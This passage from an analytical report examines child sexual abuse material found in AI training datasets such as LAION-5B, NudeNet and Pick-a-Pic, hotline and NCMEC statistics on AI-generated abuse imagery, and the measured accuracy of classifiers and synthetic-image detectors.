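About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and he expected links to CSAM to stop working sooner than most. An image that was gone by late 2023 may well have been online when a developer downloaded the dataset in 2022. He also mainly checked entries with high unsafe scores, so he would have missed abuse images that LAION's classifier had scored as harmless. Hash lists are incomplete, and the Thorn classifier was run on only part of the dataset. The dataset also contained a good deal of intimate imagery that people had probably never agreed to publish, in which a viewer often cannot tell whether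 the person is an adult.

Thiel told Hendrix that the problem was at least 30% bigger than what he had found, perhaps 30 to 50%. His gut feeling was two to five times as big, but not massively bigger. These guesses suggest thousands of images rather than hundreds of thousands.

Many of the known images were on mainstream platforms that scan for such material. Thiel explains that platforms usually check a picture when somebody uploads it. A picture posted before the platform began scanning, or before a hotline listed its hash, stays up unless the platform rescans its old files. A web crawl collects pictures of every age, so it picks up these older images too.

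### Withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published. It had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist, and LAION (2024) complained that Stanford had known of the links for weeks or months without telling LAION, the only organisation that could have withdrawn them. Security researchers normally warn the owner of a faulty product before they go public, so the complaint has some merit. But Stanford had reported the links to NCMEC and C3P, which can try to get the images themselves taken down.

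Deleting only the offending links from LAION-5B would have revealed which links they were, because public datasets of this kind keep a record of every change and anyone can compare an old copy with a new one. Thiel started the project expecting to trim the dataset but came to think it should be scrapped or substantially rebuilt.

LAION found a way round this. In August 2024 it released Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed the suspect links along with tens of millions of others, so that a comparison doesn't single out the illegal ones. Organisations with old copies can use the same comparison to clean them. LAION identified the suspect links without opening any, by comparing the hashes in its metadata with lists from three sources:

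| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Links matched |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Stanford Internet Observatory | 3,114 | 1,714 |

The matches add up to 2,861, but LAION gives the total as 2,236, presumably because some links matched more than one list. LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to CSAM known to its partners, and says claims of many thousands are therefore wrong. It also argues that more than half of these links are probably dead, since Thiel had found only 1,008 live ones.

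The figure of 2,236 links is an upper bound only on what these particular lists could match, and is a poor guide to the number of altered copies or unlisted images elsewhere in the dataset. In the table, C3P and the IWF together account for at most 1,147 of the links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only the hashes from Stanford and none of the more than 16 million from the two hotlines. Some of these may have been altered copies, which PhotoDNA can recognise but a cryptographic hash cannot. Others may have been images only on NCMEC's list, new images found by the classifier, or suspected entries that were not CSAM. Exact matching against the hotline lists found far less than Thiel's combination of methods, even though Thiel had examined only a small part of the dataset.

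LAION's point about dead links holds for anyone who downloads the images today, but not for models trained in 2022, when more of the links worked.

Besides hash matches, the less strict of LAION's two new versions leaves out entries that have both an unsafe score above 0.95 and a caption flagged as suspicious by keywords that child protection organisations recommended. This removed about 65 million entries. The stricter version lowers the threshold to 0.45, which removed about 176 million entries, or 3% of the dataset, and most of its explicit content. LAION chose 0.95 because nearly all the matches scored above 0.99. Thiel's own matches are weak evidence of this pattern because he started from high-scoring entries, but LAION's hash comparison was not restricted in that way. However, Thiel had also sent LAION hashes for 92 detected images that scored below 0.95, so the threshold alone would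 have missed some images.

### Models already trained

Removing images from a dataset does not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised LAION's improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models". He was most worried about Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on a broad range of LAION-5B, including the entries with high unsafe scores, where most of the abuse images he found were.

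Stability AI, which funded Stable Diffusion, told 404 Media that another company, Runway ML, had released Stable Diffusion 1.5. It said it had trained its own models on a filtered subset of LAION-5B, then trained them further to reduce unwanted behaviour. It did not tell The Register whether it had known about the abuse images or whether the subset contained any. Google said that it had never used LAION-5B for its Imagen generator, and that it had used the older, smaller LAION-400M only for a first research version, which Google never released.

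Runway ML took down Stable Diffusion 1.5 in late August 2024, about eight months after the audit. By then, the removal could have only a limited effect. Thiel had estimated that thousands of models were derived from version 1.5, and hobbyists had trained many of them further to produce explicit images.

The surest remedy would be to retrain a model from scratch without the offending images. Kale and colleagues note that this can be prohibitively expensive, and that whoever discovers the problem is often not the developer and may struggle to persuade the developer to retrain.

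### What presence in a dataset proves

Thiel showed that LAION-5B contained CSAM that LAION's filters had missed. His audit did not establish that these images are why Stable Diffusion can produce abuse imagery, and he did not claim that they are. He thought the images likely had some influence, but his report says that the amount present does not necessarily mean a drastic influence on the model's output, beyond its ability to combine sexual activity with children.

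Links to CSAM in a dataset do not prove that a model was trained on the images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states flatly that popular models were trained on CSAM, but Thiel examined links in late 2023, not the files developers had downloaded earlier. The inference is still strong for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because a known image that was online in 2023 had probably been online the year before, and the training did not exclude explicit pictures. It is much weaker for a model whose developer first filtered out images with high unsafe scores.

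Finding abuse images in a training dataset also doesn't prove that a model learned to produce such images from them. The few thousand abuse images were a tiny share of the billions in the dataset, which also held vast numbers of ordinary pictures of children and of adult pornography. Concept fusion could explain the ability without any abuse images. Testing the two explanations would require training two models on datasets that differed only in those few thousand images and comparing their output, which would itself mean generating CSAM.

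A small number of abuse images could still affect a model. Some of the images appeared up to eight times in a single segment, and repetition makes a model more likely to produce something resembling a particular training image. This matters most for the children in those images, because a model might reproduce their likeness.

The presence of the images is also a wrong in itself, whatever a model learned from them. Anyone who downloaded the full dataset without special precautions acquired illegal pictures of real children, and victims who had spent years trying to get their images off the internet now had to worry about research collections too. It isn't clear how the law applies here. Thiel pointed out that it was written for people who hold such pictures deliberately, or platforms with reporting systems, and not for a laboratory with a thousand abuse images somewhere among six billion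 files.

### Two smaller datasets

Thiel checked only LAION-5B, and Fortune (2023) noted that other public datasets might also contain such images. Two later audits found some, using quite different methods.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) examined NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to build nudity-detection software. *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* (2025) reports nearly 680 images that C3P knows or suspects to be CSAM or other harmful material involving minors. More than 120 of them show identified or known victims. C3P used image matching and then had its own staff look at the pictures, which Stanford could not do. It did not search for abuse images that were new to it, so its count is also a minimum.

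That is about one image in a thousand, a far higher rate than Thiel found in LAION-5B. Most of the difference is probably because NudeNet's makers set out to collect nudity, partly from adult websites, while LAION-5B consists mostly of other kinds of images. C3P also counted a broader category of harmful material and had a much smaller collection to search.

Unlike LAION-5B, NudeNet contains the image files themselves, so anyone who downloaded it had the abuse images on their own machine. It had been available for download since June 2019. C3P found more than 250 academic works that cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. C3P examined 50 of these projects more closely and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had relied on the classifier. The classifier, a tool for moderating explicit pictures, had therefore been trained partly on pictures of abused children, and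 researchers had been sharing it for years. After C3P sent a removal notice, the images it had identified were no longer available from the site that had distributed them.

The other finding concerns AI-generated images. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, examined Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of prompts and generated images. The dataset's makers collected it through a web application that showed users two images generated from a prompt and asked which they preferred. They then trained a scoring model on the choices, and other developers use that model to compare image generators and to steer them towards images that people like.

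Abdel Magid and colleagues drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries from Pick-a-Pic and kept the preferred image from each entry. They ran an object detector over these images and counted which labels tended to occur together. Where sexual labels coincided with labels for children, they checked the images and prompts. They report finding CSAM, along with pornography and sexualised pictures of women and girls. The dataset's makers had filtered it automatically with a list of keywords, but the troubling images that the researchers traced came from prompts with no explicit request, and filtering prompts does not catch content that the generator adds.

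This evidence is weaker than that from the other two audits. The researchers give no count of the abuse images, and they relied on their own reading of the detector's labels and the pictures, whereas C3P checked Thiel's matches. The dataset's makers took the finding seriously enough to withdraw the dataset promptly. A hash list would almost certainly not have caught these images, because they were newly generated. They had also entered the dataset as examples of what people prefer, so a generator trained with the resulting scores could be rewarded for producing similar images.

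### Companies' scans of their own data

Researchers scrutinized LAION-5B because it was public. Thiel suspected that other models have the same problem to varying degrees, but most developers of commercial generators don't disclose their training data, so the only evidence is what they choose to say about their own scans.

The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, reported by far the largest such finding. In 2025 Amazon sent NCMEC hundreds of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM in data it had gathered to train its AI models. Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, puts the number for the first half of the year alone at 380,000. Amazon said that it found the matches by comparing the data with hashes of known material, that none of the reports concerned AI-generated images, and that it had removed the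 content before training.

These much larger numbers can't be meaningfully compared with Thiel's, because Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately sets an over-inclusive threshold, which produces a high percentage of false positives. Even a scan that wrongly flagged only one picture in 10,000 would produce 500,000 false matches in a corpus of five billion. Amazon has not said how many pictures it scanned, what threshold it used or what share of its matches were wrong, so nobody outside the company can tell how much CSAM it found.

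A loose threshold makes sense for cleaning data, because dropping a lawful picture from a corpus of billions does the developer almost no harm, while keeping an illegal one is a serious failure. The trouble came from reporting every match to NCMEC. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tipline, said that the reports contained almost nothing about where the images came from and that nothing could be done with them. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that the reports lacked even the file and the hash value, and that it had learned of the false positives only about a week before Bloomberg published. Amazon replied that it doesn't have such details because of how it sources the data. Amazon also said, in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, that it had warned NCMEC of this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024.

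Thiel had recorded the link for every match, so C3P could check his findings and ask hosts to remove the pictures. A company that discards the link when it collects a picture can still protect its own model, but it can't help anyone find the source or a child who may be in danger.

According to McNulty, AI-related reports from companies other than Amazon came in very small volumes and included details that police could use. Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg they scan training data and have reported potential CSAM from it. Meta said it scans but would not say whether it had found anything, and Anthropic said it scans and has not reported any such material from its training data. A low number could mean clean sources, a strict threshold, a smaller corpus or a weak scan, and the companies have not published enough to show which explanation is right.

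A hash match is hard to interpret without further checks. *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) reports 92 PhotoDNA matches in a dataset of captioned images. The dataset's makers removed all 92 but judged them likely to be false positives, because Google's Gemini, which they had used to write the captions and which blocks content that endangers children, had not blocked them. This gives some reason to doubt the matches, but Gemini's filter can miss things too. Only a hotline could have settled the question, as C3P did for Thiel.

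### Cleaning with a list

LAION concluded from its experience that filters alone cannot be trusted to keep CSAM out of a web-scale dataset, and advised others to get hash lists from hotlines. That advice is sound for known images, which matching would have kept out of LAION-5B and NudeNet with little effort. Demand for such cleaning seems to have grown. A data scientist at Thorn told Bloomberg that there had been a big shift over the previous year, with some of the largest companies wanting to run Thorn's tools on their training data.

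Filtering a dataset against a hash list removes only the images that match that list. Re-LAION-5B contains no links that matched the hashes LAION had received by July 2024. Hotlines have added many images since, and some of those could be in the dataset. LAION can easily repeat the comparison because it still has the cryptographic hashes, but these cannot match resized or recompressed copies. To use perceptual hashes, someone would have to download billions of images again, and many are no longer available.

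Neither kind of hash can detect images that no hotline has seen. Thiel used a classifier to find candidates and sent only the highest-scoring ones to C3P to judge, but a full search of billions of pictures would produce far more than a few analysts could review. Partly for this reason, Kale and colleagues accept that complete removal is hard to guarantee, and they leave open whether removing, say, 99.9% would be enough. Web crawls will also collect more and more generated pictures, and any abuse images among them will mostly be new, like those in Pick-a-Pic.

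## What hotlines and reporting centres have counted

Hotline staff are among the few people who may lawfully view suspected abuse imagery, so their counts are the most direct evidence of how much AI-generated CSAM people are sharing. The main figures come from the IWF and NCMEC. Most have risen steeply, but they measure different things.

| What the figure counts | Who identified it as AI-related | Figures |
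|---|---|---|
| Illegal, realistic still images (IWF) | IWF analysts | 4,512 in 2025; 6,310 in January to June 2026 |
| Illegal, realistic videos (IWF) | IWF analysts | 13 in 2024; 3,443 in 2025 |
| Reports, mostly web addresses, with such material (IWF) | IWF analysts | 193 in 2024; 491 in 2025 |
| Reports with some connection to generative AI (NCMEC) | Mostly the company that sent the report | 4,700 in 2023; 67,000 in 2024; over 400,000 in 2025 |
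| Images and videos labelled as AI-generated (NCMEC) | NCMEC staff | Over 158,000 in 2023 to 2025 |

### The IWF's images and videos

The IWF gets reports from the public, partner organisations and its own searches, according to its *Where Our Reports Come From*. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* explains that UK law treats a generated image as a photograph if it is realistic enough to pass for one. These images make up the IWF's main count. Cartoons, drawings and obviously computer-made pictures fall under a separate law, and the IWF found only 82 illegal AI-generated images of this kind in 2025.

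The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* confirms that the number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. IWF analysts link the rise to the open release of several video generators in 2025. The IWF counted 15,036 AI-generated images and videos across the two years, 8,029 of them in 2025, which leaves 7,007 for 2024. Subtracting the videos shows that still images fell by about a third, from 6,994 to 4,586. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) puts the rise in the combined total at only 14%. The IWF's analysts think some offenders switched from making stills to making videos, though the IWF keeps no record of this.

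Stills rose sharply again in 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports 6,310 in the first half of the year, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The IWF's page for 2025 gives 4,586, which makes the increase 38%.) Comparing half a year with a whole year understates the change in the monthly rate, because the IWF confirmed about 1,050 stills a month in early 2026 and about 380 a month in 2025. But 2025 was a low year for stills, and the 2026 rate is only 1.8 times the monthly average for 2024.

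These totals also depend on where analysts look, as the IWF acknowledges. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a 2023 IWF study that found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on a single dark web forum in one month. The IWF judged 27% of the images it assessed to be illegal. Because one forum can contain thousands of illegal images, searching one more forum could noticeably change a year's total.

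Large collections affect the count of reports less than the count of files. The IWF's *Types of Reports* shows that nearly all IWF reports concern a web address. One address may hold a single picture or hundreds. The 491 AI-related reports of 2025 averaged about 16 illegal files each. Reports rose by 154% that year while files rose by 14%, so analysts were finding the material in more places but with fewer files in each.

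A smaller series comes from children's own reports to Report Remove, a British service that helps them stop sexual images of themselves from spreading. According to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році вже* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Guardian story, the service had received 420 reports of images that children believed to be faked or altered by early October 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. These figures depend on how many children know of the service and are willing to use it, rather than on how hard analysts search.

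### What an AI-related report to NCMEC means

NCMEC's figures are much larger because they mostly count submissions from companies. A report may contain many files or only a conversation. The reporting form has a box marked "Generative AI", and Pfefferkorn found that companies tick it for different reasons. A user may have generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an old abuse photograph to an AI tool. The company may also have found the file, which need not be AI-generated, in its own training data.

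This ambiguity badly distorted the figures for 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gives 440,419 reports for January to June, 64 times the 6,835 in the same months of 2024. Some accounts instead compare the first half of 2025 with the 67,000 reports for all of 2024, which makes the increase look about a tenth as large. The New York Times had earlier published a half-year figure of 485,000 under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet.

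About 380,000 of those 485,000 reports came from Amazon's scans of training data and, according to Amazon, did not concern generated images. The company has since reviewed its matches for the whole year by hand. It told the chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee in a letter that, of 1,098,047 matches, 4,376 were CSAM and 99.6% were false positives (Amazon, 2026).

Amazon withdrew the false reports, and NCMEC reduced its total for 2025 from 1.5 million to just over 400,000. The revised total is lower than the figure NCMEC originally published for the first half of the year.

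The total for 2024 may have a similar problem. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports that year. If most of them also came from training data and carried the AI mark, they would make up nearly half of the 67,000. Amazon's letter covers only 2025, and NCMEC still gives 67,000 for 2024. The growth from 2024 to 2025 is therefore uncertain even after the correction.

NCMEC now divides the reports for 2025 as follows:

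| What the report concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| AI played some part, but the report does not make clear what | over 200,000 |
| A user put a CSAM file into an AI tool, or altered one with it, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| A user uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate CSAM | over 30,000 |
| A company found CSAM in training data | over 12,000 |
| A user generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
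| Other uses, such as sexual conversations | over 3,000 |

Only the 7,000 reports in the fifth row clearly involve finished AI-generated CSAM. In the second row, the user uploaded an existing abuse file, which may have been an old photograph on a hash list. The company may even have noticed the user because the file matched the list. Some of these uploads presumably led to new images, but the category counts them together with uploads that the company blocked.

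About half of all the reports are in the first row, the unclear group. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) listed far fewer reports in this group, 133,000. Its categories added up to about 70,000 fewer than the total excluding Amazon's reports, and NCMEC seems to have since moved the leftover reports into the unclear group.

### Generated files that companies do not label

Companies also send NCMEC AI-generated files without labelling them as such. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while companies labelled just over 11,000. Companies have been able to mark individual files as AI-generated on the reporting form since October 2023, so the form cannot explain the gap for most of this period.

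A rise in labelled files can mean that companies have become better at labelling. In its index *Into the Light*, the research institute Childlight calculates that AI-related reports rose by more than 8,400% from 2023 to 2025. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026), Childlight also warns that reporting practices can make the figures look like a surge in AI-generated CSAM.

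NCMEC's latest published figures are for 2025, and those for 2026 will be hard to compare with them because some companies have changed how they report. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon now has people check its matches before it reports them. xAI has started to include users' prompts in its reports, and has resent some older reports with more complete information. In 2025 five companies sent more than three quarters of all reports, so a change at one of them can noticeably affect the total.

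Changes in the law can do the same. The rule that let companies voluntarily scan for CSAM in the European Union lapsed on 3 April 2026, and in July the EU agreed to restore it. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, reports concerning EU countries fell by about 58% when companies first lost this permission, in December 2020. The most likely explanation is that companies scanned less, since there is no reason to think abuse fell by half. A dip in 2026 could have the same cause.

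### A small share of a large total

In 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports as containing, advertising or linking to CSAM. Of these, 491 (0.16%) involved AI-generated imagery. The share was much larger among videos, where 3,443 of the 63,682 that the IWF confirmed as criminal (5.4%) were AI-generated. AI-generated files made up at most 2.5% of the 317,101 images and videos that the IWF added to its hash list that year.

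The percentages for AI-related material in NCMEC's figures are also low. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, or about 20.2 million without the ones Amazon withdrew, and about 2% of these had some connection to AI. Companies attached 61.8 million files to their reports. NCMEC's staff labelled 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, which would be less than 0.3% of the 61.8 million even if all of them had arrived in 2025.

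Many of the 61.8 million files are copies, which lowers this last percentage. According to NCMEC, 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies reported in 2025 were unique. A picture that has circulated for 20 years may be counted thousands of times, while a generated one may be counted only once. Counting each image or video once would probably raise the AI-generated share, but not by much. Even if the 158,000 labelled files were all different and had all arrived in 2025, they would be under 1% of the 21.2 million unique images and videos.

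The share can be far higher among particular groups of victims. Report Remove received 1,894 submissions in 2025, and if that total includes the 397 reports of faked images, they were about a fifth of it. Children use this service to report pictures of themselves, often ones spreading among people they know, and few such pictures would be on the websites that the IWF's analysts search. The overall percentages are therefore a poor measure of how often a teenager today encounters this kind of abuse.

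### Telling a generated child from a photographed one

All these shares count only images that somebody recognised as AI-generated, and recognising them is becoming harder. Euronews reports that the IWF's researchers label a picture as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is fake. Better generators make fewer mistakes, and the IWF adds that much of this material now looks deliberately imperfect, in imitation of amateur photography. Analysts may still spot a fake if they recognise a past victim, but they have no such clue when the child is wholly synthetic.

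The IWF's count therefore includes only AI-generated images that are realistic enough for the law to treat as photographs but that analysts can still recognise as AI-generated. As generators improve, analysts will mistake more of these images for photographs and count them as ordinary CSAM. In principle, the count of AI-generated images could level off or fall while the true number kept rising.

Analysts can also make the opposite mistake and label a real photograph as synthetic. This is more dangerous, because police might not look for a child who needs help. An analyst in doubt therefore has good reason to treat the picture as a photograph, which would lower the AI count further. In Britain the mistake makes no difference to hash matching, since the IWF lists realistic images whether they are photographs or AI-generated.

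Some images don't fit either label because they combine photographed and generated parts. Childlight recommends separate categories for fully synthetic images, altered pictures of identifiable children, and mixtures of real and synthetic elements. That would help investigators and make hotlines' figures easier to compare. Software that estimates whether a picture is synthetic might help sort them, but it makes errors.

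These difficulties make the recent growth more credible, since better generators should have made the material harder to count. The number of stills the IWF confirms each month nearly tripled between 2025 and early 2026. More searching could explain part of that increase, but it less plausibly explains the surge in videos, which came in the same year as the open video generators. Hotlines are almost certainly confirming more AI-generated CSAM because there is more of it.

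None of these counts can show how much AI-generated abuse imagery exists in total. People can generate images on their own computers and never share them, and those images reach a hotline only if police seize the computer or somebody else finds them. The counts also have no denominator, because nobody knows how many pictures analysts and companies would need to examine to find everything.

### How much was already on a hash list

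Neither the IWF nor NCMEC publishes the share of AI-generated files that were already on a hash list when found, which would be the most useful figure for judging hash matching. NCMEC divides files into unique and repeated, but those categories cover all CSAM, and a unique file is not necessarily new. An old photograph that companies reported once in 2025 counts as unique even if its hash has been on a list for ten years.

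Companies' figures don't show what share of the AI-generated imagery they report was found by hash matching. Google says that hash matching and machine learning together accounted for 99.57% of the content it reported to NCMEC in the second half of 2025, but it doesn't separate the two methods. Its estimate that about 90% of its reported imagery is known covers all CSAM, not just AI-generated imagery. NCMEC would also struggle to work out the share from the reports it receives, because its form has no specific field for which listed hash a file matched.

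Such a figure would show whether people mostly share the same generated images or mostly make new ones. If analysts found 1,000 AI-generated images on a set of websites and 700 were already on the list, matching would have caught about 70% of them, and the sensible response would be to get more services to use the lists. If only 50 were on the list, matching would have missed 95%, and services would need classifiers or some other method to find the rest.

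The images in the sample would have to be found without using a hash list. They could come from the IWF's own searches or from computers seized by the police, though neither would be a random sample of what people share. The IWF already hashes every illegal image it confirms, so it would mainly have to record whether that hash was on the list at the time.

A single percentage could still mislead, because almost no images are on a hash list on the day somebody makes them, and more are a year later. A hotline could publish separate percentages for files that first appeared in the past week, month and year. That would also show how long a new image typically circulates before matching can stop it.

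## How well classifiers recognise unseen material in tests

A classifier scores what a picture shows, so it can flag an abuse image on the day it is made, but its error rate is far higher than that of hash matching. Outsiders can't easily measure that rate because, as Kale and colleagues point out, no standardised collection of CSAM exists for evaluating classifiers. A developer's figures for its own product therefore can't be compared with a rival's. Researchers have tested a related kind of software, which estimates whether a picture is synthetic, much more openly. Those tests show how badly a classifier can perform on images unlike those in its training data.

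### Two ways to build a CSAM classifier

The direct way to build a classifier is to train a network on confirmed CSAM, labelled 1, and lawful pictures, labelled 0. An engineer usually starts with a network that already turns pictures into useful embeddings, and adds a final layer that converts each embedding into a score between 0 and 1. Training brings these scores closer to the labels. The engineer then measures how well the scores match the labels on pictures held back from training.

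If the lawful pictures were mostly landscapes and cars, the network could separate the two groups by detecting bare skin, or just people. The set therefore has to include adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children, including children at the beach or in the bath, so that neither nudity nor the presence of a child is enough to produce a high score.

Few organisations can train a classifier this way. According to Kale and colleagues, hotlines and police may train on CSAM, while AI companies generally may not. Police forces have the clearest legal authority but may lack the money or technical expertise. A hotline can give a developer limited, secure access to its material. In certain cases, a company may also extract embeddings from CSAM it has detected on its own platform and train on those instead of the images. This spares engineers from handling the images, but the classifier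 can use only the distinctions that the embeddings preserve.

The indirect method combines two models. One scores how sexual a picture is, and the other estimates the apparent age of the people in it. Software flags the picture if the sexual score is high and the estimated age is low. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), which the consultancy PUBLIC wrote for the regulator, notes that some age-assurance tools already estimate the ages of people in sexual content.

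A developer can train both models on lawful pictures, such as adult pornography and portraits of people of known age, although the abuse images in NudeNet show that a collection of supposedly lawful nudity still needs checking. However, the combination misses any abuse image that either model misses. If the first model recognises 95% of abuse images as sexual, the second recognises 90% of the children in them as children, and the errors are independent, the combination catches 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of abuse images.

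Age is the harder judgement, because people look the same just before and just after they turn 18. If the software treats everyone who looks younger than 25 as a possible child, it will flag a lot of lawful adult pornography, but a threshold of 14 will miss many teenagers. Neither model has trained on images that are both sexual and of children, which the pair is supposed to find. A model that learned to recognise sexual content from pictures of adults may therefore score pictures of children unreliably, and the developer can't lawfully check whether it does.

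Either kind of classifier covers only the categories its developer had in mind. In *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), Ofcom quotes a respondent to one of its consultations, who observed that software built to detect sexual extortion may label the solicitation of abuse material as benign. Whether that is an error depends on what the tester meant to measure.

### Scores and thresholds

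The company using a classifier chooses a threshold, and the software flags every picture that scores above it. A higher threshold flags fewer lawful pictures but misses more illegal ones. The same classifier can therefore have a recall of 99% or 50%, depending on the threshold. Recall means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

A threshold that works on one collection of images can fail on another. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) reports results for Community Forensics, a public detector of synthetic images, on pictures from a generator newer than the detector. At its standard threshold, the detector caught only 150 of 2,000 generated pictures and wrongly flagged one of 2,000 photographs. It could still tell the two groups apart, since the generated pictures tended to score higher, but most of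 them scored far below the threshold.

Ali could tell that a lower threshold would work better because he had 4,000 labelled pictures to test it on. A company whose CSAM classifier had drifted in the same way would see only a drop in flagged material, which could also mean that there was less abuse material. To tell the difference, the company would need to test the classifier on recent, confirmed abuse images, and only an authorised body can hold a collection of those.

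### Why most flags can be wrong

On an ordinary platform almost every picture is lawful, so even a low false positive rate produces many false flags. Suppose 10 million uploaded images include 100 illegal ones, and a classifier has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It would catch 90 of the illegal images but also flag about 10,000 lawful ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

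If the false positive rate is 0.001%, the classifier wrongly flags about 100 pictures, and 90 of its 190 flags are correct. For nine in ten flags to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.0001%.

In general, if a share *p* of the images is illegal, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Precision thus depends on the collection as well as the classifier, and the effect is enormous:

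| Images searched | Illegal images among them | False positive rate | Illegal images caught | Lawful images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10 million | 100 | 0.001% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 200 | 100 | 0.1% | 90 | 0.1 on average | 99.9% |

The last row describes a typical laboratory test, with equal numbers of abuse images and other pictures. A developer could truthfully advertise the 99.9% precision from such a test, even if 99 of every 100 pictures the software flagged on a large platform were flagged wrongly. The third row is closer to a suspect's seized computer, where abuse images may be common and the same software would be very useful.

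A service that acted automatically on the first classifier's flags would wrongly accuse up to 10,000 people to find 90 illegal images, so a person has to check each flagged picture before the service reports it. At half a minute per picture, the first classifier would create about 84 hours of work and the second about an hour and a half. The work is also harmful, and Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure to CSAM. A service with few reviewers can have them start with the highest scores, or raise the threshold and accept a lower recall.

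Human reviewers remove false flags, at least where they can judge the person's age. They do not catch the ten illegal images that scored below the threshold, because they see only flagged images.

Developers also need very large tests to show that a false positive rate is low enough. Ali ran a commercial detector on 200 photographs and found no false positives, but calculated that the true rate could still be as high as 1.83%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean up to 183,000 false flags on 10 million images. By the same calculation, a developer would have to test about 370,000 lawful pictures without a single error to show that the rate was below 0.001%.

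Measuring a classifier's false positive rate takes many pictures, but it is feasible because those pictures are lawful and plentiful. They need to resemble what people upload to the service in question, because the same classifier will wrongly flag more pictures on a site full of adult pornography than on one full of holiday landscapes. Measuring recall takes far fewer pictures, perhaps a few hundred for a rough figure, but they have to be CSAM.

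### Unseen files and unseen children

A classifier's measured ability to find new material also depends on how the tester divides a collection into training and test pictures. Abuse images often come in series, with the same child, room and camera. A random split will put pictures from most series on both sides. The classifier can then do well by recognising a familiar room, and the measured recall will be too high for pictures of a new child in a new place. A perceptual hash can remove near-copies from the test set but not other pictures from the same series. It is fairer to keep each series, and ideally each victim, wholly on one side. A published recall figure is hard to interpret unless the developer has explained how the collection was divided.

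In the audit of LAION-5B, Thorn's classifier helped to find abuse images that were on no hash list, which is some evidence of how classifiers perform outside the laboratory. But nobody knows how many such images the dataset contained, so the share that the classifier found is also unknown.

A classifier that responds to what a picture shows should work about as well on photorealistic AI-generated CSAM as on photographs of the same thing. I know of no theoretical reason to expect its accuracy to fall sharply.

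But generated pictures can differ from photographs in texture and lighting, and a network may rely on such details without its developer knowing. Kale and colleagues list reliable detection of harmful outputs, when there are few realistic examples to learn from, as one of the field's open problems. Someone with lawful access to both kinds of image would have to compare a classifier's performance on each and publish the results.

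### Detectors that ask whether a picture is synthetic

A synthetic-image detector is also a classifier, but it estimates whether an image was AI-generated rather than what it shows. Researchers can test these detectors on harmless images, so the evidence on them is much better.

Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six detectors on images from X posts to which users had attached a note saying that the picture was misleading. They used 10,866 AI-generated images posted between 2023 and 2025, and an equal number of genuine photographs posted with false captions. Three of the detectors were specialised programs and three were general models that can answer questions about images. The researchers did not train any of them further.

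Recall here means the share of AI-generated images that the detector recognised, and a false positive is a genuine photograph that it called synthetic. For four of the detectors, the results were as follows:

| Detector | Type | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 | False positive rate, whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | specialised | 74.7% | 39.3% | 30.5% |
| BFree | specialised | 70.7% | 41.7% | 27.8% |
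| Gemma 3 | general | 82.2% | 62.2% | 31.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | general | 61.1% | 45.7% | 21.2% |

Recall also fell for the other two, while false positive rates stayed roughly stable. By late 2025, RINE was right 54% of the time on a test where random guessing would score 50%.

Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the fall to better generators, which leave fewer of the traces that older detectors learned to find. That is probably the main cause, but the size of the fall is less certain. The general models may have seen some of the older pictures in training, which would inflate their results on those pictures. The labels are also imperfect. The researchers assigned them by combining keywords in users' notes with Gemma 3's judgement, and a manual check confirmed 91% of the "AI-generated" labels. Gemma 3 had the highest recall in the test, but this result is less impressive because the model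 had helped to assign the labels.

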